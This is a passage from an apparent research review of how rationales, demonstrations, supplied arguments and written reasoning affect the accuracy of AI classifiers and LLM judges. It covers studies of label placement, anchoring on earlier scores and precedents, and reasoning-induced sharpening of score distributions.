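Qwen3-8B's reasoning also became more specific with demonstrations. It mentioned neurological signs or delirium in 80% of its rationales, up from 13%. It gave more weight to strokes and delirium and less to general markers such as high blood pressure.

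Su and colleagues take this as evidence that the rationales contain useful information. They may be right, but the experiment didn't test the five demonstrations with only records and probabilities. Those alone might have shown the model what a high-risk record looks like and how high its probabilities should go. When asked to reason, the model never gave a probability above 0.35 before it saw the demonstrations, but went as high as 0.85 afterwards.

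Even with demonstrations, the untrained model did much worse than the average model trained on labels. Rationale-first training still taught the models something, since its average of 0.604 was above the untrained baseline. Liang, Tan and colleagues (2026) found the same in *TLRD* with data in tables, such as census and loan records. A larger model saw each row with its correct label, statistics for the whole dataset and similar past cases, and wrote a rationale. A smaller model then learned to produce the rationale and the label from the row alone. On a census task, this raised an 8-billion-parameter model's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged items that are correct with the share of true cases caught, from 57.9 to 65.7. XGBoost, a conventional decision-tree method that uses no rationales, scored 72.0 on that task and scored higher on all six datasets.

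Liang and colleagues wanted readable explanations as well as accurate predictions. They note that a language model trained only on labels tends to stop producing explanations. A developer might therefore accept some loss of accuracy to get reasons that people can inspect. The next group of experiments suggests that this loss may be unnecessary.

### Putting the label first

In a separate experiment, Su and colleagues kept the text of the rationales but moved the label in front of them. The table gives ROC-AUC for the three ways of training each model.

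| Model | Label only | Rationale, then label | Label, then rationale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.782 | 0.738 | 0.814 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.771 | 0.676 | 0.788 |

With the label first, both models did at least as well as with labels alone, and they still produced an explanation. The same rationales therefore hurt performance only when they came before the label, as the hindsight argument predicts.

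The losses from rationale-first training are smaller here (0.044 and 0.095) than in the main experiment (about 0.13). The main experiment averaged over many settings, some of which suited the task poorly. For instance, one sampling method reduced the label-only average from about 0.77 to 0.615. The direction of the effect is well supported for this task, but its size depends on the settings. The small advantage of label-first over label-only training is less certain. On a related measure that gives more weight to false alarms, Qwen3-8B scored slightly lower with label-first training (0.505) than with label-only training (0.516).

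Earlier studies also favoured putting the label before the rationale. Alderete and colleagues report that Wadhwa and colleagues (2024) got better results with the rationale after the label than before it on every model and dataset they tested. Jang and Lukasiewicz (2021) had found that predicting the label first always made training more efficient. The accuracy of Camburu and colleagues' 2018 label-first model barely changed when it learned to write explanations, which is consistent with both findings.

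Alderete and colleagues applied the label-first format to a safety classifier. They trained models with about 400 million parameters on 29,095 prompts that people had labelled safe or unsafe. One version learned to produce only the verdict, while another learned to add a one-sentence reason after it, using hindsight rationales that an 8-billion-parameter model had written.

They trained each version with full fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's weights, and with LoRA, which uses fewer computing resources by freezing those weights and training a small number of additional ones. Under LoRA, adding the reason raised balanced accuracy by 4.0 percentage points, from 78.7% to 82.7%. Under full fine-tuning, the increase was 1.3 points, too small to distinguish from the variation between training runs.

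The benefit was larger on prompts like the server question. OR-Bench contains thousands of harmless prompts that look dangerous. The LoRA model trained on verdicts alone wrongly flagged 66% of them, and the one trained with reasons flagged 29%. The share of truly toxic prompts caught also rose from 82% to 88%, so the model trained with reasons wasn't just flagging less of everything. Still, 29% would be a very high false-alarm rate for a deployed filter. The larger model that wrote the reasons flagged less than 3% of the harmless prompts when prompted to classify them, with no training for the task.

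Part of the 4-point gain may be due to a poorly tuned baseline. When Alderete and colleagues halved the learning rate of the verdict-only model, its accuracy rose by 1.67 points. They didn't try the lower rate on the model trained with reasons. If it wouldn't have improved that model, the gain from reasons would shrink to about 2.3 points.

Still, the rationale took up most of the training text here, so even a small gain counts against the idea that rationales harm classifiers by taking up so much of it.

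It is less obvious why a reason should help when the model writes it only after giving its verdict. Chen and colleagues (2025), whom Alderete and colleagues cite, suggest that it makes training concentrate on difficult items. When the model leans toward the wrong verdict, it also assigns a lower probability to the correct reason, which adds to the loss on the items it would get wrong.

### Filler, shuffled words and borrowed reasons

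A reason in the training data contains information about the item, agrees with the label, and adds text that the model must learn to predict. To separate the effects of these three properties, Alderete and colleagues retrained the LoRA model with substitutes for the reason.

One substitute for the prompt's own reason was a single sentence, about as long as an average reason, repeated after every verdict. Accuracy was 78.2%, slightly below the 78.7% for the verdict alone, so extra length by itself did not help. A reason written for a different prompt, chosen at random, gave 80.3%. A reason from another prompt with the same label gave 81.1%. For the server question, that would be a true explanation of why some other prompt is safe. Both gave lower accuracy than the prompt's own reason, which gave 82.7%.

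*Regularization Through Reasoning* (Shah, Cogill and colleagues, 2025) seems at first to contradict the result for the repeated sentence, because it reported that random words in place of explanations could also improve a grader. The grader was a 7-billion-parameter model trained with LoRA to rate conversations on a five-point scale for naturalness, comprehensiveness and relevance to the topic. Each training label was the average of 12 scores, which came from three language models that each answered four prompts. One of the three, Mixtral 8x7B, also merged the 12 accompanying explanations into one.

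They trained and tested such graders on six collections of conversations. With explanations, the loss on test scores was lower in all 18 combinations of collection and quality. The error of the predicted scores improved less consistently. For naturalness on one collection, the mean squared error was the same with and without explanations, and the mean absolute error was higher with them.

For naturalness, Shah and colleagues also replaced the explanations with random words. Averaged over their seven test sets, the mean squared error was 0.0179 with labels alone, 0.0124 with real explanations, and 0.0168 with random dictionary words. It was 0.0154 with random words taken from the real explanations, and 0.0150 when those words came only from explanations of the same score.

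The table shows the improvement from each substitute as a share of the improvement from real explanations, which puts the two experiments on a common scale.

| Text added to the label | Safety classifier | Conversation grader |
|---|---|---|
| The same sentence every time | none | not tested |
| Random dictionary words | not tested | 21% |
| Text or words from any item's explanation | 42% | 45% |
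| Text or words from explanations with the same label | 60% | 53% |
| The item's own explanation | 100% | 100% |

In both sets of results, about half of the benefit remained when the added text came from explanations of other items, and somewhat more remained when those items had the same label. The results disagree about text unrelated to the task, but the experiments used different controls for this. The safety classifier was trained with a repeated sentence, which it learned within a few hundred steps, so the sentence then added almost nothing to the loss. The other experiment used random words, which a model can never learn to predict because they change with every item.

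Unpredictable text might act as regularisation, keeping a model from fitting its training labels too closely. Shah and colleagues saw signs of this. Their label-only models often began to do worse on test data after one pass through the training set, while the models with explanations remained stable. The safety classifier results also fit, since halving the learning rate, a much simpler way to restrain training, improved accuracy almost exactly as much as adding reasons borrowed at random. Some of the benefit in both studies may therefore have had little to do with what the explanations said.

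The evidence that completely random words help is weak, however. On three of the seven test sets, they did the same as labels alone or slightly worse. Shah and colleagues give single results without showing how much they vary between training runs. For the safety classifier, the standard deviation between runs was about two percentage points, and Alderete and colleagues used up to 15 runs per version to get reliable averages.

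The studies also differ in their labels. People labelled the safety prompts, whereas models scored the conversations and explained their scores. Learning those explanations may make those particular models easier to imitate. That can't fully account for the benefit, because explanations also reduced the error on 500 conversations that people had scored. But this set included only conversations on which two annotators agreed completely, so it left out the ambiguous cases in which a rationale is most likely to mislead.

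Shah and colleagues also don't specify whether the score or the explanation came first in the output. If the explanation came first, a test that supplied the correct explanation before measuring the loss on the score would have made the task much easier. The comparisons of predicted scores are therefore safer evidence than the 18 comparisons of loss.

According to Alderete and colleagues' review, Wadhwa and colleagues found that shuffling the words within each rationale preserved most of the benefit. They also found that a few words connecting the item to its label worked as well as the full rationale. For the server question, "process" and "program" might be enough. Rationales seem to help training largely by pointing out relevant words, and much less by making a coherent argument. Zaidan and colleagues' annotators pointed out relevant words too, by highlighting phrases in film reviews.

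In the same study, meaningless filler before the label worked better than the label alone, but not as well as a rationale. Zhu and colleagues also put placeholders before the label, but found no such benefit. Filler before a verdict could in principle give a model more computation for reaching it, which filler after the verdict can't, but these two results don't settle whether models learn to use the extra computation.

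### Rewarding a model for its own rationales

In all of these experiments, the model learned to imitate rationales that another model had written. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, instead let the model write its own rationales and rewarded the good ones. Their classifiers judged pairs of images and captions that are harmless separately but harmful together, such as a picture of a printer producing banknotes with the caption "make quick cash".

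They first trained each model on labels alone. A model with 7 billion parameters then reached a macro-F1 of 91.6 on test items from the same collection, where macro-F1 is the F1 score averaged over the harmful and harmless classes. On three other collections of memes, its average was only 59.6. (Another table in the paper gives 90.2 for a label-only model on the first collection. With 96 test items, the difference amounts to about one item.)

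In a second stage, the model described the image and text, explained what they meant together and gave a verdict. It received a reward of 1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one. A small language model could add up to 0.4 for the quality of the reasoning, or up to 0.1 if the verdict was wrong. This grader checked whether the reasoning connected a detail of the image with the text, relied on evidence the model had stated and led to the verdict.

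Saha and colleagues compared three models before and after this stage. When they trained on any of three collections and tested on a different one, the second stage improved the result in all 27 comparisons, by an average of 2.5 points. When they trained on a fourth collection, Facebook's Hateful Memes, the second stage improved performance on that collection by an average of 8.9 points but lowered it in seven of nine tests on the others. They suggest that inconsistent labels may be the cause, since earlier researchers had found disagreement among the Hateful Memes annotators.

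The baseline in these comparisons may have been unfairly weak. Every model had to reason before its verdict, although the label-only models had learned to answer with a single token. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on Hateful Memes averaged 64.2 on the other collections with a one-token answer, but only 55.2 with reasoning. After training on a collection of memes about COVID-19, the two formats were about equal (62.7 and 62.9), and the second stage still raised the average to 64.0. Reward training therefore plausibly helps, but only slightly.

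Here, however, the rationale came first and did not harm the verdict for most collections. Two differences from the dementia experiment could explain this. The model was trained under the conditions of actual use, because it had to write each rationale without knowing the label and was penalised when the rationale led it to the wrong verdict. The task also has a natural intermediate step, combining the image with the caption, whereas a dementia patient's record may contain nothing that determines the outcome.

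Saha and colleagues attribute much of the improvement in verdicts to the reward for correct verdicts, while the extra reward for good reasoning mostly improved the explanations. A developer who wants only accurate labels may gain little from grading the reasoning as well.

### Larger models and human rationales

The trained models in these experiments had between 400 million and 13 billion parameters, far fewer than the largest models now used as judges. Larger models may suffer less harm, because more than half of the errors that Zhu and colleagues examined came from illogical rationales, and a stronger model should write fewer of those. The result held for a 13-billion-parameter model, but the range of sizes tested is a narrow basis for predicting how a much larger model would behave.

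Dementia prediction gives less reason for optimism. The misleading rationales were medically plausible, and the task was difficult because similar records can have different outcomes. A larger model might write more persuasive rationales for wrong predictions. It might also learn to express doubt, but rationales written to justify a known label give it few examples to learn from.

Models also wrote nearly all the rationales, usually after seeing the correct label. The effect of seeing the answer first varies by task. Alderete and colleagues cite one study in which justifying a known answer improved performance on common-sense questions. In another study, by Lee and colleagues (2026), training on reasoning written to reach a known answer lowered accuracy by up to 27 percentage points on the hardest problems.

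Having people write the rationales would not by itself remove the problem. Camburu and colleagues' annotators also saw the label before they explained it, and accuracy fell when the predicted label depended on explanations written by a model trained on theirs. A cleaner test would use reasons that experts recorded before anyone knew the outcome, such as a doctor's examination notes, and would include the reasons that turned out to be wrong. A model trained on these could learn how often a convincing reason leads to the wrong conclusion, which it can't learn from successful explanations alone.

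## Prompting experiments with explanations written by others

Developers can also give a grader explanations written by others without training it, by putting them in its prompt. Some prompts contain demonstrations with reasons attached, and others contain an argument about the item under review. Because the model stays the same, researchers can add or remove an explanation and see how the verdict on the same item changes.

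### Explanations in demonstrations

Ye and Durrett (2022) made an early comparison in *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, using three sets of 250 test items. The first contained artificial puzzles, such as working out from a list of short sentences who hangs out with a student. The second came from HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs, with two decoy paragraphs added. The third came from e-SNLI, Camburu and colleagues' collection of sentence pairs.

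Each prompt had between 6 and 32 demonstrations, which gave either the answer alone or the answer with an explanation before or after it. A model copies the format of its demonstrations, so if the explanation comes after the answer, the model answers before it writes its own explanation, and any change in accuracy must come from reading other people's explanations. If the explanation comes first, the model's own explanation can also affect its answer.

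Ye and Durrett tested four models that newer ones have long since replaced. The table gives their accuracy on e-SNLI, in percent.

| Model | Answers only | Explanation last | Explanation first |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0 | 43.4 | 39.3 |
| GPT-3 | 43.3 | 48.7 | 40.4 |
| InstructGPT | 56.8 | 59.4 | 41.8 |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1 | 69.4 | 75.6 |

On e-SNLI, InstructGPT gained 2.6 points from reading explanations, but fell 15 points below its starting level when it also had to write one before answering, which left it not far above the 33% expected from guessing among three labels. The strongest model, text-davinci-002, gained almost nothing from reading explanations and 6.5 points from writing one before answering. Its e-SNLI result varied a lot with the choice of demonstrations (standard deviation 7.6 points), but it also gained 14.9 points on the artificial puzzles and 4.7 on HotpotQA.

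Across all twelve combinations of model and dataset, reading explanations changed accuracy by less than one point on average and raised it in only five. The largest gains and losses came when a model wrote its own explanation before answering. On HotpotQA, this helped all four models, by 2.9 to 5.0 points, which fits the theory that written steps help when an answer requires several facts. But OPT lost 10.9 points on the artificial puzzles, which also require two facts. Written steps apparently don't help, even on a task with several steps, if the model writes them badly.

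In *Can language models learn from explanations in context?*, Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022) reported more encouraging results. They added explanations to demonstrations for 40 difficult tasks and found that the explanations helped, but only in large models. Size can't be the only factor, because OPT has 175 billion parameters and gained little. Ye and Durrett could not say why text-davinci-002 did so much better than InstructGPT, because OpenAI had not described how the two models differed.

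### Explanations that fit the answer but not the facts

Ye and Durrett also checked whether the models' explanations were factual, meaning that they agreed with the text in the prompt, and consistent, meaning that they supported the model's answer. When asked how many chapters a manga series had, InstructGPT gave an explanation that was consistent but not factual. It wrote that the series had 64 chapters and answered 64, but the passage gave 24 for that series and 64 for a different one.

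InstructGPT's explanations often supported its answer but disagreed with the text. On the artificial puzzles, when the model answered first, 95% of its explanations supported its answer but only 52% agreed with the text. On HotpotQA the figures were 82% and 69%. A person who checks only whether a grader's reasons lead to its verdict would therefore accept many false reasons.

The pattern did not hold everywhere. When InstructGPT explained its answer to the puzzles before giving it, 73% of its explanations were factual and only 65% were consistent. It often copied true sentences that did not lead to its answer. The rationale "it asks about killing" has the same defect.

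An explanation that does little to improve a model's own answer can still help a separate program find its mistakes, because a false explanation can be a sign of a wrong answer. For the puzzles, Ye and Durrett checked InstructGPT's five most likely answers in order and accepted the first whose explanation matched the text, which raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The check was unusually easy, because a correct explanation had to repeat two sentences from the prompt word for word. On e-SNLI they could only measure how many words the explanation shared with the first sentence of the pair. Adjusting the model's probabilities with this score gave 68.5% accuracy, compared with 65.4% for an adjustment that ignored the explanation. Both adjustments were trained on 128 labelled examples.

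### Explained examples for graders

Few studies of grading, which differs from question answering, isolate the effect of explained examples. Chu, Li and colleagues (2026) came close in *Optimizing In-Context Demonstrations for LLM-based Automated Grading*. They had GPT-4o-mini mark short answers by school students and teachers, mostly on a scale from 0 to 2. Each example in the prompt included a rationale for its score. In their method, the rationale also explained why the neighbouring scores would be wrong. For a score of 1, it described what the answer had that a 0 would lack and what it needed to earn a 2.

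Experts wrote a few of these rationales, and GPT-4o-mini wrote the rest as hindsight rationales. The method also searched for pairs of similar answers with different scores, to show the grader where the boundary between scores lay. On the teachers' answers, accuracy was 59% with the demonstrations the experts supplied, 66% with an earlier search method, and 71% with the new one.

Every method used demonstrations with rationales, so the better choice of examples could account for the entire improvement. The lead over the earlier search method is also small, at about nine of roughly 186 test answers. The demonstrations in Su and colleagues' dementia experiment likewise don't separate the effect of the rationales from that of the choice of examples.

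Human-written explanations are rarer still. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) asked three models whether extracts from European Court of Human Rights cases supported a finding that someone's rights had been violated, and whether the extracts were sufficient to reach that finding. A legal expert had already answered both questions for 30 sets of extracts and commented on the answers. Some prompts included the expert's verdicts and comments on four other sets, with the comments either in their brief original form or polished.

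Polishing the comments improved agreement with the expert in only one of six comparisons, by 0.01 on Cohen's kappa. Whether adding examples helped depended on the model. For judgments of whether the extracts were sufficient, Llama's kappa fell from 0.40 without examples to 0.30 with brief comments and 0.27 with polished ones, while Gemma's rose from −0.03 to 0.20 and 0.21. With only 30 sets, none of these differences is reliable; the 95% interval around Llama's 0.40, for example, runs from 0.05 to 0.71. The experiment also had no prompt that gave the expert's verdicts without comments, so it can't separate the effect of the comments from that of the examples.

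A much larger study of student writing, *Lessons Learned in Assessing Student Reflections with LLMs* (Elaraby and Litman, 2025), had graders explain their own scores. It used 17,509 short comments that students had written after lectures, and the graders rated how specific each comment was from 1 to 4. Elaraby and Litman measured agreement with human scores by quadratic weighted kappa, a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises a disagreement more heavily the further apart the two scores are.

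They tested the best of three models, Mistral-8B, with and without a written explanation before the score, in eight kinds of prompt. The explanation raised agreement in three, lowered it in four and made no difference in one, and the average change was almost zero. The choice of examples mattered more. Agreement was 0.532 with three randomly chosen examples and 0.624 with three that resembled the comment under review. A small classifier trained on several thousand scored comments reached 0.658, higher than any of the prompted models.

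The model was explaining its own scores, so these results are not evidence against demonstrations that include explanations. They suggest that a developer with a limited budget should look for better examples first. Few studies have tested whether adding a human-written reason to a well-chosen example helps a grader.

### Reasoning between the examples and the answer

A rationale's position in the prompt can matter as well as its content. In *The Curse of CoT*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave 16 models demonstrations without explanations and asked them either to answer directly or to reason first. The nine collections of tasks each had a hidden rule, such as how one grid of symbols turns into another or how English sentences translate into an artificial language. Direct answers were 5.1 percentage points more accurate on average. On the two collections where the researchers varied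 the number of demonstrations, the gap grew as they added more.

The reasoning may have lowered accuracy by separating the demonstrations from the answer. One experiment tested this by having six models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as the irrelevant text got longer. Another experiment placed each model's own reasoning ahead of the demonstrations, so that nothing came between the demonstrations and the answer. Accuracy recovered substantially but stayed below that of direct answers.

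The content of the reasoning also lowered accuracy. On two of the collections, the models did worse with real reasoning than with the meaningless text, even when the meaningless text was longer. They were worse at working out a hidden rule than at applying one they had been given. In one artificial language, they found the rule and applied it correctly in only 5% of cases, but still answered 17% correctly when they reasoned first, so they must often have reached the right answer despite the rule they had written down.

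A grader faces a similar problem when its prompt contains marked examples but no explanation of the marks. It may imitate the marking better than it can describe it, and a wrong description could then lead to a wrong verdict. If the examples came with an explanation, the grader would not have to guess the rule. However, most grading has no exact hidden rule, so the loss may not be the same size as in puzzles.

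### Arguments about the item under review

An argument about the item being judged can influence the verdict more directly than a reason attached to another example. Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025), in *Arguments that Alter Minds*, tested how such arguments affect people and models. They took 100 multiple-choice questions about everyday life and social situations and kept the correct answer and one wrong answer for each. GPT-4o wrote an argument for and an argument against each of these 200 answers. Human raters and 17 models then scored how plausible each answer was, from 1 (impossible) to 5 (very likely), when shown one argument, both or neither.

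One question was where a person without a car might listen to talk radio in private, and the correct answer was a bedroom. The argument for this answer was that a bedroom is a private space, and the argument against it was that many people share one. Neither argument added any facts about the person in the question.

The arguments still shifted the ratings. Arguing for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by 0.8 to 1.0 points among models and by just under 0.5 among people. Arguing against a correct answer lowered its rating by 1.1 to 1.7 points among models and by 1.1 to 1.4 among people.

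When the argument supported a correct answer, models raised their ratings by about 0.3 points, while people lowered theirs by 0.3 to 0.4. Palta and colleagues suggest that arguing for something obvious makes people suspect it is less certain than they thought. The human ratings without arguments came from an earlier study, so a simpler explanation may be that the two groups of people used the scale differently.

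The most important test of a grader is whether its ratings still separate correct answers from wrong ones. The table shows the difference between the average ratings of correct and wrong answers on the everyday-life questions, calculated from the averages that Palta and colleagues report.

| Raters | No argument | Argument for | Argument against | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.94 | 1.05 | 1.32 | 1.46 |
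| OpenAI models | 2.06 | 1.28 | 1.08 | 1.27 |
| Other models | 1.24 | 0.63 | 0.49 | 0.58 |

Every kind of argument reduced the difference in ratings between correct and wrong answers, by 38% to 60% among models. Part of this comes from the limits of the scale, since a correct answer that already averages 4.3 has little room to rise, while a wrong one at 2.2 has plenty. But the difference also shrank when raters saw both arguments, which pushed in opposite directions, so showing a grader both sides didn't restore its original judgement.

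OpenAI's models reacted more strongly than the others, perhaps because another OpenAI model had written the arguments. Nobody rated the arguments for soundness, so the experiment can't show whether any of the raters distinguished good arguments from bad ones.

### Anchoring and learning

A grader may be right to change its verdict after reading an argument. If the argument points out a real mistake in an answer, the score should fall. The grader is learning if it changes its verdict only when the argument is sound, and anchoring if it moves towards whatever argument it is given, regardless of merit.

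The term "anchoring" comes from psychology. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, recount the best-known experiment, by Tversky and Kahneman. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at a number and then estimated what percentage of the countries in the United Nations were African. Those who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%.

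Anchoring can look like an improvement if researchers test only one kind of item. Suppose a classifier flags 20 of 100 safe prompts and 80 of 100 unsafe ones. A researcher then attaches an argument for "unsafe" to every prompt, and the classifier flags 40 safe prompts and 95 unsafe ones. It catches 15 more unsafe prompts, but its accuracy falls from 80% to 77.5%. A researcher who tested only the unsafe prompts would see the gain and miss the loss in accuracy. If the classifier had only learned from the arguments, without anchoring on them, it would have flagged more of the unsafe prompts and no more of the safe ones.

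Real graders probably both anchor on arguments and learn from them. To separate the two effects, an experiment must attach both sound and unsound arguments to items with trustworthy labels. The shift that unsound arguments cause measures anchoring, and any extra shift from sound ones measures learning. Palta and colleagues partly did this by attaching the same kinds of argument to correct and wrong answers.

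A random score contains no information about the text being graded, so any systematic response to it is anchoring. Kapetanovic and colleagues had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with and without a note claiming that the text was a revision and had previously received a certain score. They drew that score at random from below the pass mark of 4. Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when the note was included. The average drop was 0.41 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.71 for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, whose pass rate fell by 22 percentage points.

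They found a similar effect in a company's data with human labels. When the prompt presented a wrong label as the earlier verdict, about 10% of the judgements that had been correct switched to the wrong label. Neither written reasoning nor a warning to disregard the earlier result reduced the total effect, although the warning improved accuracy on the company's data.

The judges may have responded more to the signs of an earlier failure than to the number itself. For GPT-4.1, adding the note changed the probabilities of the possible scores a great deal, but changing the number in it made little further difference. The judges also weren't told that the earlier score was random, and a low earlier score would normally be some evidence of a weak text. The experiment shows that judges accept such evidence without checking it against the text they are grading. It can't show whether a high earlier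 score would have raised their scores, because all the random scores were low.

**True, false and empty labels.** Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, describe a design with more kinds of cue. A judge compares two summaries of the same document, one by a language model and one by older software. The texts never change, but the prompt may label their origins correctly, swap the labels, attach official-looking badges with no information, or leave out labels altogether. They define a judge as cue-invariant if its verdicts and explanations are equally stable across these versions:

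P(r | X, C) = P(r | X)

where r is the judge's ranking, X the texts and C the cue. A similar condition applies to measurable features of the explanation.

Under the definition, a label may change the judge's verdict or only the reasons the judge gives for it. Tests that measure only verdicts would miss the second effect, which matters to anyone who uses the explanations to check the judge. The design can detect anchoring but not learning, because even a correct label indicates only who wrote a summary, not whether it is good. Replacing the labels with arguments that experts have rated for soundness would allow the design to measure both anchoring and learning.

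**Past cases with changed decisions.** *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating anchoring from learning, and used more recent models. The models approved or denied requests under written policies, such as the refund rules of Steam, an online games shop. The prompt included three similar past cases with their decisions but no reasons.

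In one request, a customer had played a game for three hours, an hour over the limit for a guaranteed refund, and complained that an update had removed an advertised feature. When the three past cases ended in denial, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash refused the refund in all six trials. When the researchers changed only those decisions to approvals, it granted the refund in all six and cited the similar cases. One of the altered cases involved a banned account, which has no right to a refund under the policy.

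Across 65 borderline requests, changing the decisions in the past cases from denial to approval raised the approval rate by 41.7 percentage points for DeepSeek and 32.7 for GPT-5.6 Luna. The comparison used past cases that deserved approval and others that deserved denial, so one set of decisions was always wrong, but the models still followed them.

The facts of the past cases had the opposite effect. When the past cases were shown without decisions, DeepSeek approved the new request 26.2 points less often if those cases deserved approval than if they deserved denial. The new request may look weaker by comparison, for example when a customer asks for a refund after three hours of play and the three past customers had played for less than two.

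The drop in approval could have been learning, if the comparison had exposed real weaknesses in the requests. To test this, Yao and colleagues asked three people to judge 40 of the requests from the policy alone. Learning should have lowered approval mainly for the requests that people would deny, but approval fell by 23.3 points for those and by 24.6 points for the requests that people would approve. The 95% interval for the difference between the two drops runs from about −25 to +24 points, so the test could have missed a fairly large learning effect.

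DeepSeek gave more weight to past decisions on similar cases. Changing the past decisions moved approval by 43 points when the cases were close copies of the request, but by only 9 points when they resembled a different request under the same policy. Giving similar cases more weight is reasonable, but DeepSeek didn't reliably check whether the decisions were right. Yao and colleagues chose requests on which DeepSeek was undecided, where outside influence should be strongest, so these numbers would probably be too high for clear cases.

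### Irrelevant sources and good references

Supporting documents can have the same effect as arguments. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) had a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, look for errors in answers that other models had written from retrieved passages. Human annotators had already marked the real errors. The judge saw each answer alone, with the passages it came from, or with a placebo, a source of similar length from a different item.

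| Material beside the answer | Share of marked errors found | False positives per error-free answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 12.4 |
| Placebo source | 76.1% | 20.9 |
| True source | 92.3% | 7.5 |

The placebo made the judge appear better at finding errors, but it also raised false positives by 69%. The judge flagged more problems overall, and some of the extra ones happened to be real errors. The true source increased the number of errors found and reduced false positives, as one would expect if the judge was learning from it. The absolute numbers are high partly because Kumar and colleagues ran the judge three times and counted every flag from every run.

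Even a correct and relevant text can mislead a judge that misuses it. In a test on news summaries, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge the original article, either alone or with a good summary by a human writer. The judge wrongly flagged 31% of the correct sentences when it had only the article and 70% when it also had the human summary. Balanced accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.8%. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, but the judge seems to have treated any fact missing from the human summary as an error.

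Adding a reference answer to the supporting material raised balanced accuracy by about five points on questions with a single correct answer. Disagreement with the reference is good evidence of an error on these questions, but not on questions where many answers would be acceptable. Whether supplied material is sound therefore depends on the verdict it is meant to support, and experiments that separate anchoring from learning must account for this.

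Warning the judge may only make it rely on something else. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges used the texts of documents and a separate record to assess whether the documents were up to date. Where the record had a gap, they missed problems they had caught from the texts alone. When told that the record was incomplete or less authoritative, Gemini and GPT-5.5 again caught most or all of these problems, and Claude again caught seven of the eight it had missed.

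But false alarms rose again, to about the level of judges who saw only the texts. The judges had apparently switched from trusting the record to trusting the texts, without weighing the two for each document. The test used only 24 pairs, and Claude's recovery was not statistically significant. If the pattern holds more widely, warning a grader about an unreliable rationale would restore its original judgement, including the mistakes it makes without a rationale.

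## Experiments that switch reasoning on and off

A grader's own reasoning is easier to isolate than an explanation from someone else, because researchers can have one model grade the same items twice, once with written reasoning before the verdict and once without. With an ordinary language model, they do this by changing the prompt. Many newer models have a reasoning mode that developers can switch off, or an effort setting that controls how much the model writes.

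*To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague et al., 2024) found that written reasoning, or chain of thought, helps models mainly with mathematics and symbolic logic. *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (Liu, Geng et al., 2024) found that it can lower their performance on tasks where thinking also makes people worse. Grading doesn't belong wholly to either group, because checking a calculation is much like solving a mathematics problem, but comparing the tone of two replies is not.

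### The spread behind a score

Before a judge writes a score, it assigns a probability to every score it could give. Developers usually take the most probable score, known as the mode. They can also take the mean, which weights each possible score by its probability. The mode and the mean can lead to different verdicts, as in this invented example.

| Answer | Probability of 6 | Probability of 7 | Probability of 8 | Mode | Mean |
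|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 7 | 7.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 7 | 6.8 |

Both answers have the same most likely score (the mode), but A has the higher mean. Now suppose the judge reasons first, decides that each is "a good answer with minor flaws", and gives each a 0.98 probability of scoring 7, with 0.01 on 6 and 0.01 on 8. Both means are now 7.0, so the slight preference for A has disappeared. This narrowing of the score distribution is called sharpening.

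Wang and colleagues compared accuracy with and without reasoning in four judges: GPT-4o, Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Prometheus-2-7B, a small model trained specifically for grading. The judges scored both answers in each pair from 1 to 9. A judge earned one point if it gave the higher score to the answer that people preferred, and half a point for a tie. The judges scored 2,985 pairs from RewardBench, a standard test for graders, and 1,132 pairs from MT-Bench on which all the human judges had agreed.

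Wang and colleagues measured how much reasoning sharpened the score distributions of two of the judges, GPT-4o and Llama. On RewardBench, with scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's distribution averaged 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, or about 0.8 and 0.3 points on the original nine-point scale. Llama's fell from 0.101 to 0.060 with reasoning.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench, in percent, when the judges scored one answer at a time.

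| Judge | Mode, with reasoning | Mode, without | Mean, with reasoning | Mean, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1 | 84.0 | 87.4 | 88.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6 | 72.2 | 72.7 | 79.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4 | 62.7 | 63.8 | 72.1 |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3 | 66.0 | 64.6 | 75.2 |

Removing the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 points with the mean but only 1.4 with the mode. A developer who looks only at the judge's written score would therefore miss most of the effect, and with GPT-4o would conclude that reasoning helps a little.

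The mean does better than the mode largely because it breaks ties. Without reasoning, GPT-4o's most probable score was the same for both answers in 17% of the RewardBench pairs, and the mean picked the right answer in 72% of those. Since a tie already counts as half a point, breaking ties should add 0.17 × (0.72 − 0.50), or about 3.7 points, to GPT-4o's accuracy, and the actual difference was 4.0 points. For Llama, which tied on 35% of pairs, the same calculation gives 6.7 points, and the actual difference was 7.1. Ties were still common on a finer scale. When GPT-4o could give any score from 1 to 99, its most probable scores tied on 20% of pairs.

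Wang and colleagues also had the judges score both answers in a single prompt. Removing reasoning improved accuracy in 30 of the 40 comparisons that used the mean, which covered four judges, both ways of scoring and five test sets (MT-Bench and the four parts of RewardBench).

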